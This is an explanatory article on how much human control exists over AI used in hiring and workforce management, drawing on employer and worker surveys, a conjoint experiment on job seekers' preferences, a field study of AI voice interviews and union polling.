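# Human control over AI in hiring and people management: what employers and workers want, and how it is built in

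## What does AI decide about applicants and employees, and what can human control over it mean?

Human resources (HR) departments recruit staff, set pay, arrange working time and judge performance, and software now does part of that work. HR AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to make, recommend or prepare decisions about job applicants or employees. It partly overlaps with algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses that term for software, with or without AI, that wholly or partly automates a human manager's tasks. A program that fills next week's rota from a fixed list of rules is therefore algorithmic management but not HR AI. HR AI also includes tools that rank CVs using patterns learned from past hires, even though the applicants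 don't yet have a manager at the firm.

Human control over such software can range from a recruiter's freedom to ignore a score to the power of employees' elected representatives to keep a system out of the firm. People differ in which forms of control they want, and a popular form can still change few decisions, so we need separate evidence on what people want and what each form of control does. A stated preference is what people say they want, and a revealed preference is what they choose when the choice has consequences. A conjoint experiment gathers stated preferences by asking people to choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how each feature affects the choice.

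### From job advertisement to dismissal

De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of AI involvement in management in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament. In AI-assisted management, the software prepares information, such as a dashboard of performance figures, and a manager interprets it. In AI-augmented management, the software makes recommendations, such as proposed shifts, which a manager reviews and approves before they take effect. In AI-automated management, the software decides with little or no human involvement. They judge that many systems now in use are at the first two levels. The level depends as much on how the employer sets up a tool as on the tool itself. For example, a scheduling tool that recommends shifts will decide them instead if the employer switches off the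 approval step.

Software may make decisions that affect hiring before anyone applies. An employer writes a job advertisement and picks a platform, and the platform's system then selects which users see it. *AI in human resource management* (Berg and Johnston, 2025), a paper for the International Labour Organization, describes an experiment in which Lambrecht and Tucker ran a gender-neutral Facebook advertisement for a job in science and technology. Fewer women than men saw it. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute this to the higher price of advertising to women, which leads a system built to get the most views for the money to show the advertisement to more men. No recruiter made that choice, and women who never saw the advertisement had no decision they could appeal.

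The next step is screening. A CV screener compares each application with the employer's criteria and with patterns in earlier data, then filters or ranks the applications. Berg and Johnston describe a firm that would have considered any qualified engineer, but whose system rejected a graduate of a prestigious university because his engineering degree was a Bachelor of Arts rather than a Bachelor of Science. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes a sequence in which the system retrieves a pool of candidates, filters it, ranks the remainder and only then assesses individual cases. Errors in the early stages limit the later ones, because even a perfect ranking cannot recover a candidate the first search missed.

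Some applicants then play games or talk to a machine. In one test they pump up a digital balloon for a reward, and the software infers their appetite for risk and their reaction time from how they play. For video interviews, Berg and Johnston distinguish "AI-assist", where the software makes a recommendation that a person can review, from "AI-led", where it selects candidates without human review. A recommendation can be based on very little. A 2024 pilot at the Treasury Board of Canada aimed to find people with a "growth mindset". The system transcribed recorded interviews and scored candidates by how often they used words such as "growth" and "learning", and the score was one input to the hiring decision. A recruiter would struggle to weigh that score sensibly without knowing that it is a word count.

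Software mostly prepares information for pay decisions, by forecasting what a candidate will cost or comparing what other firms pay. Berg and Johnston do not yet consider AI widespread in this area.

Employers can use more kinds of tools once a person is hired. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a policy brief on the survey behind the 2025 working paper, lists fifteen uses. Four instruct workers by allocating schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients or explaining how to do a task. Seven monitor workers, tracking things such as working time, speed, location, fatigue and the tone of calls and emails. The remaining four evaluate workers by setting targets, keeping a leaderboard, rewarding good performance or sanctioning poor performance. An instruction takes effect as soon as it reaches the worker, so the tools that instruct either make the decision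 or need only one approval before it takes effect. Monitoring tools provide information for later decisions, and a log of slow afternoons has no effect until a person, or another rule in the software, acts on it.

The list does not include dismissal. The closest item is sanctioning poor performance. Across the six countries, 14% of firms use software for this, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance. Software probably influences dismissals earlier, through the speed logs and ratings that a manager brings to the disciplinary meeting. The manager who signs the dismissal letter may be relying on figures that nobody has checked.

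### How many firms and workers

In the summer of 2024, the OECD surveyed mid-level managers at 6,047 firms with at least 20 employees. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one of the fifteen tools, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more tools, while European firms typically had three to five and most Japanese adopters had a single type. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had a tool to instruct workers and 67% had one to monitor them, but only 35% had one to evaluate them.

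The OECD attributes these high numbers to its broad definition, which includes software that collects data on workers without processing it. None of the fifteen uses concerns recruitment, so the survey doesn't measure how many firms use software to screen CVs. That is a gap, because much of the debate about HR AI is about hiring.

Surveys of workers produce lower figures. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, interviewed 36,644 people face to face in 35 countries for its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*. De Micheli and colleagues calculate from these data that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers, from about 27% in Portugal and Greece to 70.1% in Denmark. They compare this with three other surveys from the same year, and the four results for Germany alone range from 16.5% to 78%.

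| Survey, 2024 | Who answered | What counted | Germany | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers | A computer program monitors performance, allocates tasks or determines working hours | 38.1% of workers | 42.3% |
| Eurobarometer | Workers | Digital tools at the workplace for any of six management functions, hiring included | 47.5% of workers | 51.3% |
| European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks | The person who knows most about health and safety, in establishments with five or more employees | Machines, systems or computers that allocate work or monitor workers | 16.5% of establishments | 14.5% |
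| OECD employer survey | Mid-level managers, in firms with 20 or more employees | Any of fifteen uses of software that partly or fully automates a manager's task | 78% of firms | 79% (four countries) |

Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts. The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if one department uses one tool, even though most of the firm's employees may never come across it. The survey of enterprises also went to employers, but it included very small establishments, where such tools are rarer, and covered fewer uses. Workers can report only what they notice, and someone who receives a rota by email may not know that a program wrote it. The order of countries also changes between surveys. Denmark is at the top of the working conditions survey but below the EU average in the Eurobarometer. De Micheli and colleagues conclude that the surveys provide no clear benchmark.

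The same interviews can also give different totals. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which covers only employees, reports that a program monitors the performance of 19%, allocates tasks to 18% and determines the working hours of 10%. These shares add up to 47%, so they are consistent with a total of 42.3% only if hardly anyone experiences more than one of the three. That seems unlikely, because monitoring and task allocation are most common in the same sectors. A different cut-off seems a more likely explanation. People could answer by degree, and Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts everyone who answered "to a large extent" or "to some extent". Estimates for working hours also vary widely. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* cites a survey in which 24% of EU workers have their working time allocated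 automatically through digital devices, more than double Eurofound's 10%.

A cautious reading is that most sizeable firms in the United States and the large EU economies own at least one such tool, but that for any single function, only a minority of workers report that a program directs or monitors them.

### Who holds control, when it acts and what it changes

Control over these tools varies in who holds it, when they use it, and what it covers. The holder can be a recruiter or manager, the applicant or employee affected, the workforce acting together, or an outside auditor. They can use it before the employer buys the system, while someone configures it, when a decision is made, or afterwards. Control can cover the system's purpose, the criteria it applies, a single decision, or whether the employer keeps using the system.

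The timing of human control matters because early choices settle much of the outcome. Berg and Johnston describe an AI system by its objective, its data and its programming. A recruiter who first meets the system as a ranked list on a screen cannot change any of these, and if the software was bought from a vendor, even the employer may have little power to change them. Berg and Johnston argue that the best way for HR professionals to learn to judge such systems is to take part in designing them. Participatory design extends this idea by having designers work with everyone who will use the system or be subject to it.

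Most of the forms of control that recur in surveys, contracts and laws act later. Decision authority is about who makes the final decision: the system alone, a human after the system has screened, or a human after the system has made a suggestion. A human is in the loop if they must act before the system's output takes effect. Override is the power of a manager or recruiter to depart from that output. An explanation is information about how the system reached its output or which facts counted. It changes nothing by itself, but the other powers are hard to use without it. Twenty-seven percent of managers who use such tools told the OECD that they had trouble following the software's logic.

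The person affected may have a right of appeal, where a human reviews the decision, or an opt-out, where a human does the evaluation from the start instead of an automated system. A bias audit compares a system's outcomes across groups, such as women and men, but does not give any individual a new decision. Collective control is workers' influence, through a union or works council, over whether and how the employer uses a system. A works council is a body elected by a firm's employees, with legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent.

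| Form of control | Usual holder | When it acts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | Recruiter or manager, if the employer assigns it to a person | Assigned in configuration, exercised at the decision | One decision at a time |
| Override | Recruiter or manager | At the decision, sometimes afterwards | One decision |
| Explanation | Manager or person affected | At the decision or afterwards | Nothing directly; it supplies grounds for an override or appeal |
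| Appeal | Person affected | Afterwards | One decision |
| Opt-out | Person affected | Before the decision | The procedure for one person |
| Bias audit | Outside auditor | Before use or at intervals afterwards | Criteria or continued use, if the employer acts on the findings |
| Collective control | Union or works council | Before purchase, in configuration and during use | Purpose, criteria or use |

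Nearly all the forms of control that an individual can invoke affect only that person's case. If the engineer with the Bachelor of Arts wins his appeal, he gets an interview, but the filter keeps rejecting other applicants with the same degree until someone edits the criterion. An audit or a works council can address the criterion itself, but neither helps the engineer much in the short term, and an audit that compares men with women would probably miss a fault in how the system reads degree titles. Collective control also varies considerably in strength. Managers at almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey say their firm consults workers or their representatives, but an employer can consult them and still overrule every objection, whereas workers or representatives with a right of consent can stop the purchase.

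### Two examples of "a human decides"

Zhao and Wei separate what software may do in the workflow from who makes the employment decision, a distinction that the phrase "a human decides" tends to blur. The software may observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, or carry it out. It can contact and interview candidates by itself, and even decide which ones to reject along the way, while a person keeps the final say on hiring. None of the 40 works they coded establishes that software can safely make the final employment decision alone.

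Suppose four firms each receive 400 applications for one job and use AI to screen the CVs. At the first, the software puts qualifications and work history into a table, and a recruiter reads all 400 entries. At the second, it ranks the applications, and the recruiter reads from the top and stops at around 30. At the third, it filters out 370 applications, and the recruiter sees only the other 30. At the fourth, it marks 370 applications "reject", with a short reason for each, and a recruiter has to confirm every rejection.

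All four firms can truthfully say that a human makes the hire, but their arrangements for the 370 are very different. In the first firm, the recruiter has looked at them, if only in summary. In the second, nobody formally rejected them or read them, although the recruiter could have scrolled down. In the third, the recruiter can override the system, but this doesn't help people who never appear on the screen. Only the fourth has a human confirm each rejection, and how well this works depends on the recruiter's time and attention. With 370 confirmations to get through, the obvious danger is automation bias, the tendency of a human reviewer to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Zhao and Wei list "decorative approval" among the failures a recruiting system should guard against, and their remedy is to show the reviewer the pool, the filters, the evidence and the uncertainty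 before anything goes out. They also want missing information to stay "unknown". If a screener assumes that applicants who don't mention a work permit don't have one, the reviewer may have no way to notice that decision.

A manager's control over shift scheduling can also vary widely. She may write the rota herself, using the software's forecast of customer numbers. She may approve a finished rota, with freedom to swap people as long as total hours stay within head office's limit. Or the software may publish the rota directly and she handles the complaints, so by the time she overrides it, employees have already arranged childcare around their shifts.

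Employees can at least see their rota and object to it, which rejected applicants often cannot usefully do, and a bad rota is replaced the following week. But shifts depend on one another, so a successful appeal against a Saturday shift probably moves it to a colleague. The cause may be what the system is set to optimise. De Micheli and colleagues cite a Swedish transport case in which a system that optimised pick-ups and drop-offs increased drivers' stress and neglected their need for meals and toilet breaks. A manager who approves such a schedule each morning can restore one driver's lunch break, but putting breaks into every schedule requires changing what the system optimises. The people who can do that are usually those who configure the system, or representatives who can negotiate over its configuration.

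## What control do job applicants want over AI that screens and interviews them?

Job applicants are in a weaker position than employees. They have no representatives at the firm, they often cannot tell which tool read their CV, and the simplest way to object is to apply elsewhere. Most research on the control they want therefore asks people to judge hiring systems described to them. In these surveys, very few people accept AI that makes the hiring decision alone. Yet when a recruitment firm let real applicants choose between a human interviewer and an AI one, most chose the AI. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys mostly ask who should make the hiring decision, whereas the applicants were choosing who would interview them.

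### Few people would let AI make the decision

Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults online. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final hiring decision without human supervision, and a further 34% would let it assist. For each of five decisions (hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure), between 45% and 54% of respondents wanted no AI at all. Respondents agreed much more about disclosure, with 76% saying employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants and fewer than 6% disagreeing.

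The percentages are approximate because the respondents came from an online panel, which the researchers matched to the population with quotas and weights. The gap between "decide" and "assist" is probably too wide to be explained by the sampling. Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to explain it either, since 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool and 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI.

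Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 adults in Switzerland in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after it. Respondents picked the best of four arrangements for each of seven uses of AI, including selecting a person for an interview based on their CV. The AI could decide by itself, the AI could decide while a human always checked and stepped in if necessary, a human could decide with the AI's advice, or a human could decide with no AI involved.

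Hiring was among the least accepted uses of AI in both years. By 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted only humans involved in the most consequential decisions, among which Baumann and colleagues count hiring, prisoner release and medical decisions. The hiring question was about who gets an interview, a step that many employers already hand to software. Across all seven uses, the share who wanted only humans involved rose from 18% to 26% between the two surveys, and 7% wanted AI to decide by itself in 2023. The most popular arrangement, at 41%, was a human who decides with the AI's advice.

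Two surveys are not enough to establish that generative AI caused the change. When Baumann and colleagues ran the later one three years ago, fewer than half of their respondents had tried ChatGPT. The American figures from 2026, at least, contain no sign that wider use has made people willing to let AI make the decision.

Smaller studies of HR have had similar results. In *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair, trust them less, and are less inclined to pursue a job with an employer that uses them. How strongly people react depends partly on how much of the decision the algorithm makes.

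These survey answers don't show what would change people's minds. A respondent who refuses to let AI decide may assume that it makes many mistakes, and might accept a system that made few. A question about a single arrangement also can't show whether someone would prefer a human decision-maker, a right of appeal or an audit. Finding out requires an experiment that varies these features independently of accuracy.

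### What job seekers choose when accuracy varies too

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran a conjoint experiment with 1,919 US job seekers. Each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems and had to choose which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by.

Six features of the system varied. For decision authority, the AI decided alone, the AI screened applicants before a human decided, or the AI made suggestions and a human decided. The error rate, meaning the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, was about 10%, 20% or 30%. The other four features were present or absent: a meaningful explanation, the option of a human instead of the AI from the start (the opt-out), human re-review after a rejection (the appeal), and an independent bias audit.

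Wang and colleagues showed each of 1,919 respondents eight pairs of systems and asked them to choose one from each pair, which gave 30,704 system descriptions in total. Respondents chose 57.9% of the systems that offered an appeal and 42.3% of those that did not. Appeals were assigned at random, so the two groups had the same mix of error rates, decision-makers and other features, apart from random variation. The difference of 15.6 percentage points, or 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore the effect of offering an appeal.

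Researchers call this quantity an average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes and the others vary at random. Wang and colleagues estimate all the effects in one linear regression, and adjust the margins of error because one person's eight choices are not independent of each other.

| Change in the hiring system | Effect on the probability of choice |
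|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| Appeal available | +0.156 |
| Opt-out available | +0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation given | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit available | +0.068 |

The 95% confidence intervals for effects other than accuracy extend at most 0.014 either side of the estimate, so the ranking is reliable except between the opt-out and the explanation, which are too close to rank.

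Respondents valued having a human decide more than any other form of control, and about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. They also valued a bias audit, but it ranked last, at less than half the value of an appeal. Wang and colleagues had predicted that the audit would rank last because it gives a rejected applicant nothing to use.

The small gap between the two human arrangements is more surprising. Whether a human could still see the applications that the AI would turn down moved choices by only 0.030, though it should matter a great deal to someone at risk of wrongful rejection. In an exploratory comparison, Wang and colleagues also found that the gap stayed the same as the error rate rose, although more errors should make it more valuable to have a human look at the rejected applications. Respondents seem to have reacted mainly to the words "human decides", and much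 less to what the human would see.

The preference for a human decision is widespread. In the raw data, 77% of respondents chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, though eight choices are too few to classify any one person reliably. The effect was somewhat larger among women (0.289) than men (0.253). The three-quarters of respondents who believed an AI had evaluated them before valued a human decision about as much as the rest did.

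### Accuracy against a human decision

Suppose 100 qualified people apply for jobs through each of two systems. In System A, the AI decides alone and wrongly rejects 10. In System B, the AI makes suggestions and a recruiter decides, and the process wrongly rejects 30. The systems are otherwise identical.

Moving from A to B adds 0.287 for the human decision and subtracts 0.285 for the extra errors, so the net change is practically zero (0.002). The averages for each feature also show the two systems to be about equal. If the effects simply add up, respondents would choose each system about 46% of the time against a randomly drawn rival. If B also offered an appeal and A did not, B would be ahead by 0.158.

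The effects share a scale, so readers can compare their sizes, but Wang and colleagues warn against using them to infer how much of one thing job seekers would trade for another. For example, the results do not show that job seekers would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants in return for a human decision.

One reason is that each effect is an average over people who may disagree. If half of all job seekers cared only about accuracy and the other half only about having a human decide, systems A and B would score the same, although nobody would be willing to trade one feature for the other. They would also score the same if everyone were indifferent between them. An average effect also combines how many people want something with how much they want it, so it can even be the opposite of what the majority prefers.

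If an employer replaces recruiters with a more accurate system, the accuracy alone is unlikely to win over applicants. But applicants still care about errors, even when a recruiter is in charge of the system. Respondents chose 64% of systems with a 10% error rate and 36% of those with a 30% error rate.

### Is control valuable for the errors it corrects?

Wang and colleagues designed the experiment to separate two explanations of why applicants want control. Both come from research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the way a decision is made as well as its result.

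The error-correction account, in the tradition of Thibaut and Walker's 1975 work, is that people want a say because it gives them some influence over the outcome. Under this account, job seekers value an appeal because it may reverse a wrongful rejection. They should therefore value it more when a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejects 10%, because there are three times as many mistakes to correct.

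On the other account, people also judge their standing by how they are treated during a procedure. Letting applicants speak and answering them shows them that their case deserves attention. Lind and Tyler developed this view in the 1980s, and several experiments that Wang and colleagues cite support it. Folger found in 1977 that having a voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found in 1990 that people judged a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to change the decision.

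In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey similarly found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much. If applicants also value control that barely improves the result, an appeal should be worth about as much to them under an accurate system as under an inaccurate one.

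The second prediction, that something stays the same, is harder to test. A study may find no significant change only because it has too few participants to detect one. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they declared that a change of less than 0.05 in a feature's effect, as errors rose from 10% to 30%, would be too small to matter. They then calculated a 90% confidence interval for the change in each effect. If the whole interval lay between −0.05 and +0.05, they could rule out a change of 0.05 or more in either direction.

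| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Inside the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human decision (both versions combined) | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

The result for the appeal matters most because appeals are meant to reverse wrongful rejections. The appeal's value hardly changed, and both the appeal and the opt-out would have passed even with a bound of 0.03.

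A human decision failed the test because its interval extends beyond −0.05. Its advantage over AI deciding alone rose slightly, from 0.285 to 0.289, as wrongful rejections increased from 10% to 20%, then fell to 0.239 at 30%. The advantage fell only at the highest error rate, and this fall runs counter to the error-correction account, which predicts that a human becomes more valuable as errors rise.

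The measured preference for human involvement drops when a system performs badly, but Wang and colleagues do not conclude that people lose faith in humans, because the drop depends on how they measure it. By a rough calculation from their averages, respondents chose a system that decided alone and had a 30% error rate only about a fifth of the time. A share that low cannot fall much further, which narrows the gap between that system and the other options. A logit model, which allows for this by measuring changes in odds instead of percentage points, shows no significant drop.

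Another, simpler reason may be that the description gave one error rate for the whole system, so respondents could read 30% as the combined error rate of the AI and its human decision-maker. In that case, the human would not seem like much of a safeguard, because the process wrongly rejected three in ten qualified people even with a human in charge.

The same ambiguity weakens the case that respondents valued an appeal for its own sake. If they assumed that the error rate already took account of successful appeals, they had no reason to value an appeal more when the rate was higher. Wang and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have doubted that appeals work at a firm that makes many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Some respondents may also have just counted the attractive features in each column, which would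 keep the value of every feature fairly constant whatever their reasons for wanting it. The experiment is evidence against the idea that applicants value appeals simply because they correct errors, but it can't establish which other explanation is right.

A study of legal decisions makes the alternative more plausible. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm were less fair than decisions by a human. The difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the human barely scrutinised it. This held fully for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals.

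A cursory review will catch few errors, so catching errors is probably not why people approve of it. If applicants react to hiring decisions as people do to court decisions, an employer could win their acceptance with a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends. Opinion surveys cannot measure how often real reviewers catch mistakes.

### A human after the rejection

Zhou, Li and Cao examined what happens after an AI rejects someone in two mixed-method studies published in 2026. According to Zhao and Wei's summary, people reacted better to the organisation when a human manager reviewed the case after the rejection. This agrees with the conjoint experiment, in which job seekers wanted an appeal even when a human had made the original decision. They valued the appeal slightly more in that case (by 0.025), although the difference was no longer significant in the logit model.

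A better opinion of the organisation benefits the employer, but the applicant may still have no job. The result does not show that the manager's review corrected wrongful rejections.

Human involvement may also make a rejection harder to bear, even for applicants who want a human to decide. Universität Bielefeld (2026), in *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen*, describes an experiment on applicants' reactions to rejection by a human or an algorithm. Their immediate emotions did not differ significantly, but people rejected by a human reported more rumination and self-blame, each by about half a standard deviation. Applicants may find an algorithm's decision easier to dismiss as impersonal.

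Other studies suggest that the human's exact role matters. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on loan decisions in which adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair people thought the process was. They suspect their own results differed because their respondents read that a human "decides", whereas a supervisor watches over a decision that the system makes. They also cite a lending study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

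The conjoint experiment did not address speed, which is one of its main limits. Wang and colleagues presented every feature as having no drawbacks. In practice, an appeal takes effort and may come after the employer has filled the job, and opting out may put the applicant in a longer queue. "Human re-review" could mean a careful second reading or a glance at the same score, and respondents had no way to know which. If respondents had been told about such drawbacks, they might well have valued the appeal and the opt-out less relative to an explanation that arrives with the decision.

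The choices were also hypothetical. Respondents could not reject both systems, so the results show which features made a system more attractive, but not how many people would refuse to apply. Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and are not representative of American job seekers. Their average age was 37, and 35% were unemployed and looking for work. No system had an error rate below 10%, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would want an appeal against a system that was almost never wrong.

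### What applicants do when they can choose

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for real entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits for other companies. Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to one of three groups. A human recruiter interviewed the first group, and an AI voice agent, which disclosed at the start that it was an AI, interviewed the second. Applicants in the third group could choose between the two.

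The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whom to hire, and the firm told applicants this.

In the group with a choice, 78% picked the AI.

This result is compatible with the surveys, because applicants could choose only whether a person or an AI interviewed them. A recruiter judged the interview either way, which is close to the arrangement that Wang and colleagues' respondents liked best. The 78% who chose the AI interviewer therefore have no bearing on the finding that fewer than one in ten Americans would allow AI to make unsupervised hiring decisions, and their choice is consistent with the 34% who would let AI assist.

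Jabarian and Henkel's result is harder to reconcile with the large minorities, close to half of respondents in the American survey, who wanted no AI in such decisions. The difference may be partly due to who took part. Jabarian and Henkel's applicants were mostly optimistic about AI, and the more optimistic ones were more likely to choose it. They were also applying for a particular kind of job in one country, and had already decided to apply.

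Survey respondents were also answering a different question, since they are usually judging a rule for everyone, whereas an applicant wants to get through the next interview. Chicago Booth Review reports three reasons that the researchers think may have played a part: applicants may see the AI as fairer or more objective, they may like a standardised interview, and the AI is always available. The last reason has little to do with control, because someone who can do the interview tonight may prefer that to waiting for a recruiter, whatever they think about AI in hiring.

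There is some evidence that applicants saw the AI as fairer. Of those interviewed by a human, 5.98% reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but they rated both kinds of interview similarly on stress and comfort, and were about as likely to recommend the firm to a friend after either. People with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, perhaps because they expected to make a better impression on it than on a recruiter.

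On average, an AI interview did not reduce an applicant's chance of a job offer. Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the group that the AI interviewed and 8.70% of the group that humans interviewed. In their revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also find no decline in new hires' productivity. The recruitment firm had no role in the analysis, according to the 2025 version's disclosure, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

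When applicants had no alternative to an AI interview, 5% ended the conversation because they were unwilling to speak to an AI. That is far fewer than one might expect from stated opinions. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited by Wang and colleagues, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Wang and colleagues' own respondents also rated their intention to apply to such employers (3.24 out of 5) higher than their belief that employers have a right to decide this way (2.85). People who need a job may go along with a procedure they think is wrong, so a steady flow of applications is poor evidence that applicants approve.

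Applicants can also drop out without giving a reason. *Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment with real vacancies in which only about 25% of invited applicants completed an AI interview. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and the result doesn't show whether the others dropped out because of the AI, the length or a weak interest in the job.

In Jabarian and Henkel's choice group, only 22% of applicants chose to speak to a human. Yet in the conjoint experiment, the option of a human evaluation from the start was one of the features that made systems more attractive. One option concerns the interview and the other the evaluation, but many people may want a way out that they don't expect to use. If few applicants use an opt-out, an employer can't safely conclude that applicants would be happy to lose it.

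Using an opt-out can also have a downside. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up work by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who used data from the experiment to model what happens when employers draw conclusions about applicants from their choice of interviewer. Weaker candidates were more likely to choose the AI, so the choice gives employers information about ability.

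If employers ignore an applicant's choice of interviewer, the model predicts that they hire more people, including more poor matches, which benefits workers at firms' expense. If employers use the choice without applicants realising, they select better, which helps stronger applicants and hurts weaker ones. Applicants who know that employers draw conclusions from their choice can choose more strategically, but weaker applicants still end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

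These results come from a model, and recruiters in the field may behave differently. But the model exposes a problem with the penalty-free opt-out in the conjoint experiment. To protect weaker applicants, an employer would have to ignore what their choice of interviewer reveals, and in the model, ignoring it costs the employer money.

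## What control do employees and their representatives want over systems that manage them?

Employees work under a management system every day, whereas applicants meet a hiring system only once or twice. Some employees also have elected representatives who can argue with the employer about the system. What employees want depends on the decision. For dismissal and discipline, they mostly want a person to hear their side and decide. For evaluation and pay, they care more about what the system counts. They also want some freedom in how they do their tasks, and they want to know what the employer monitors and to limit it. Large polls focus on the human decision-maker, while the more detailed evidence on targets, tasks and evaluation comes from small groups of people.

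### Dismissal and discipline

David Binder Research ran a poll in April 2026 for the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of trade unions in the United States. *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, an article in the union-friendly newspaper People's World, reports that 95% of respondents supported a rule giving a person the final say in decisions about individual workers and their jobs, more than supported any other proposal in the poll.

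The respondents may not all have been workers. AFL-CIO's press release, *New Polling*, refers to both "working people" and "voters". People's World reports a sample of 1,164 registered voters, including 364 union members whom the pollster deliberately over-represented, and a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* reports 1,588 respondents. The smaller number fits better, because a simple random sample of 1,164 would have a margin of 2.9 points and one of 1,588 a margin of about 2.5, but the source of the larger number remains unexplained. Registered voters include retired people, and the AFL-CIO release reports one result only for "those currently working", which implies that some respondents had no job. The 95% is therefore better evidence of public support for a rule about workers than of what employees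 want from their own employer.

The AFL-CIO also has an interest in the result. The poll tested the federation's own programme, the Workers First Initiative on AI, and the federation's president called the results a mandate and promised to organise around them in the 2026 midterm elections. The federation had already called for worker input, from research through to collective bargaining, in its principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The item on human decisions also left out any drawback, such as slower decisions, that might have reduced support.

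The AFL-CIO also released results from a poll with Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation. *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, an article in the union newsletter The School Leader, reports that 79% of voters in that poll opposed using AI without meaningful human oversight and 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce it. Support for the closest items in the Binder poll was higher, at 95% and 85%. Human oversight had more support than worker voice in both polls, but the 13 to 16 point differences between two polls from the same sponsor mean the exact percentages deserve little weight.

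Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), a survey requested by the European Commission rather than a union, also found majorities for both. It found that 74% of Europeans thought it important to ban fully automated decisions at work, and 77% wanted rules that involve workers and their representatives in designing and adopting technology. About 26,000 people took part, according to *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) published to argue for new EU legislation. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that a majority in the same survey also supported using robots and AI to make decisions at work. People may have supported both this and the ban because the ban would still let employers use the software as long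 as a person took part in the decision.

People may want a human to decide partly so they can hold someone responsible. In an AFL-CIO focus group, one union member said that an algorithm "can't be held accountable for unfair labor practices", and that an employer could claim nobody had made the decision.

Workers also want a chance to explain themselves. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 workers from 16 Amazon warehouses in 12 US states and followed three online groups where warehouse staff exchange advice. Scanners record how long each worker goes between items, and a gap of more than a few minutes counts as "time off task". The worker then has to tell a manager what happened. One interviewee said that more than two hours of unexplained time meant instant dismissal. In the interviews, a manager decides whether to excuse the time, although People's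 World describes such dismissals as generated by an algorithm.

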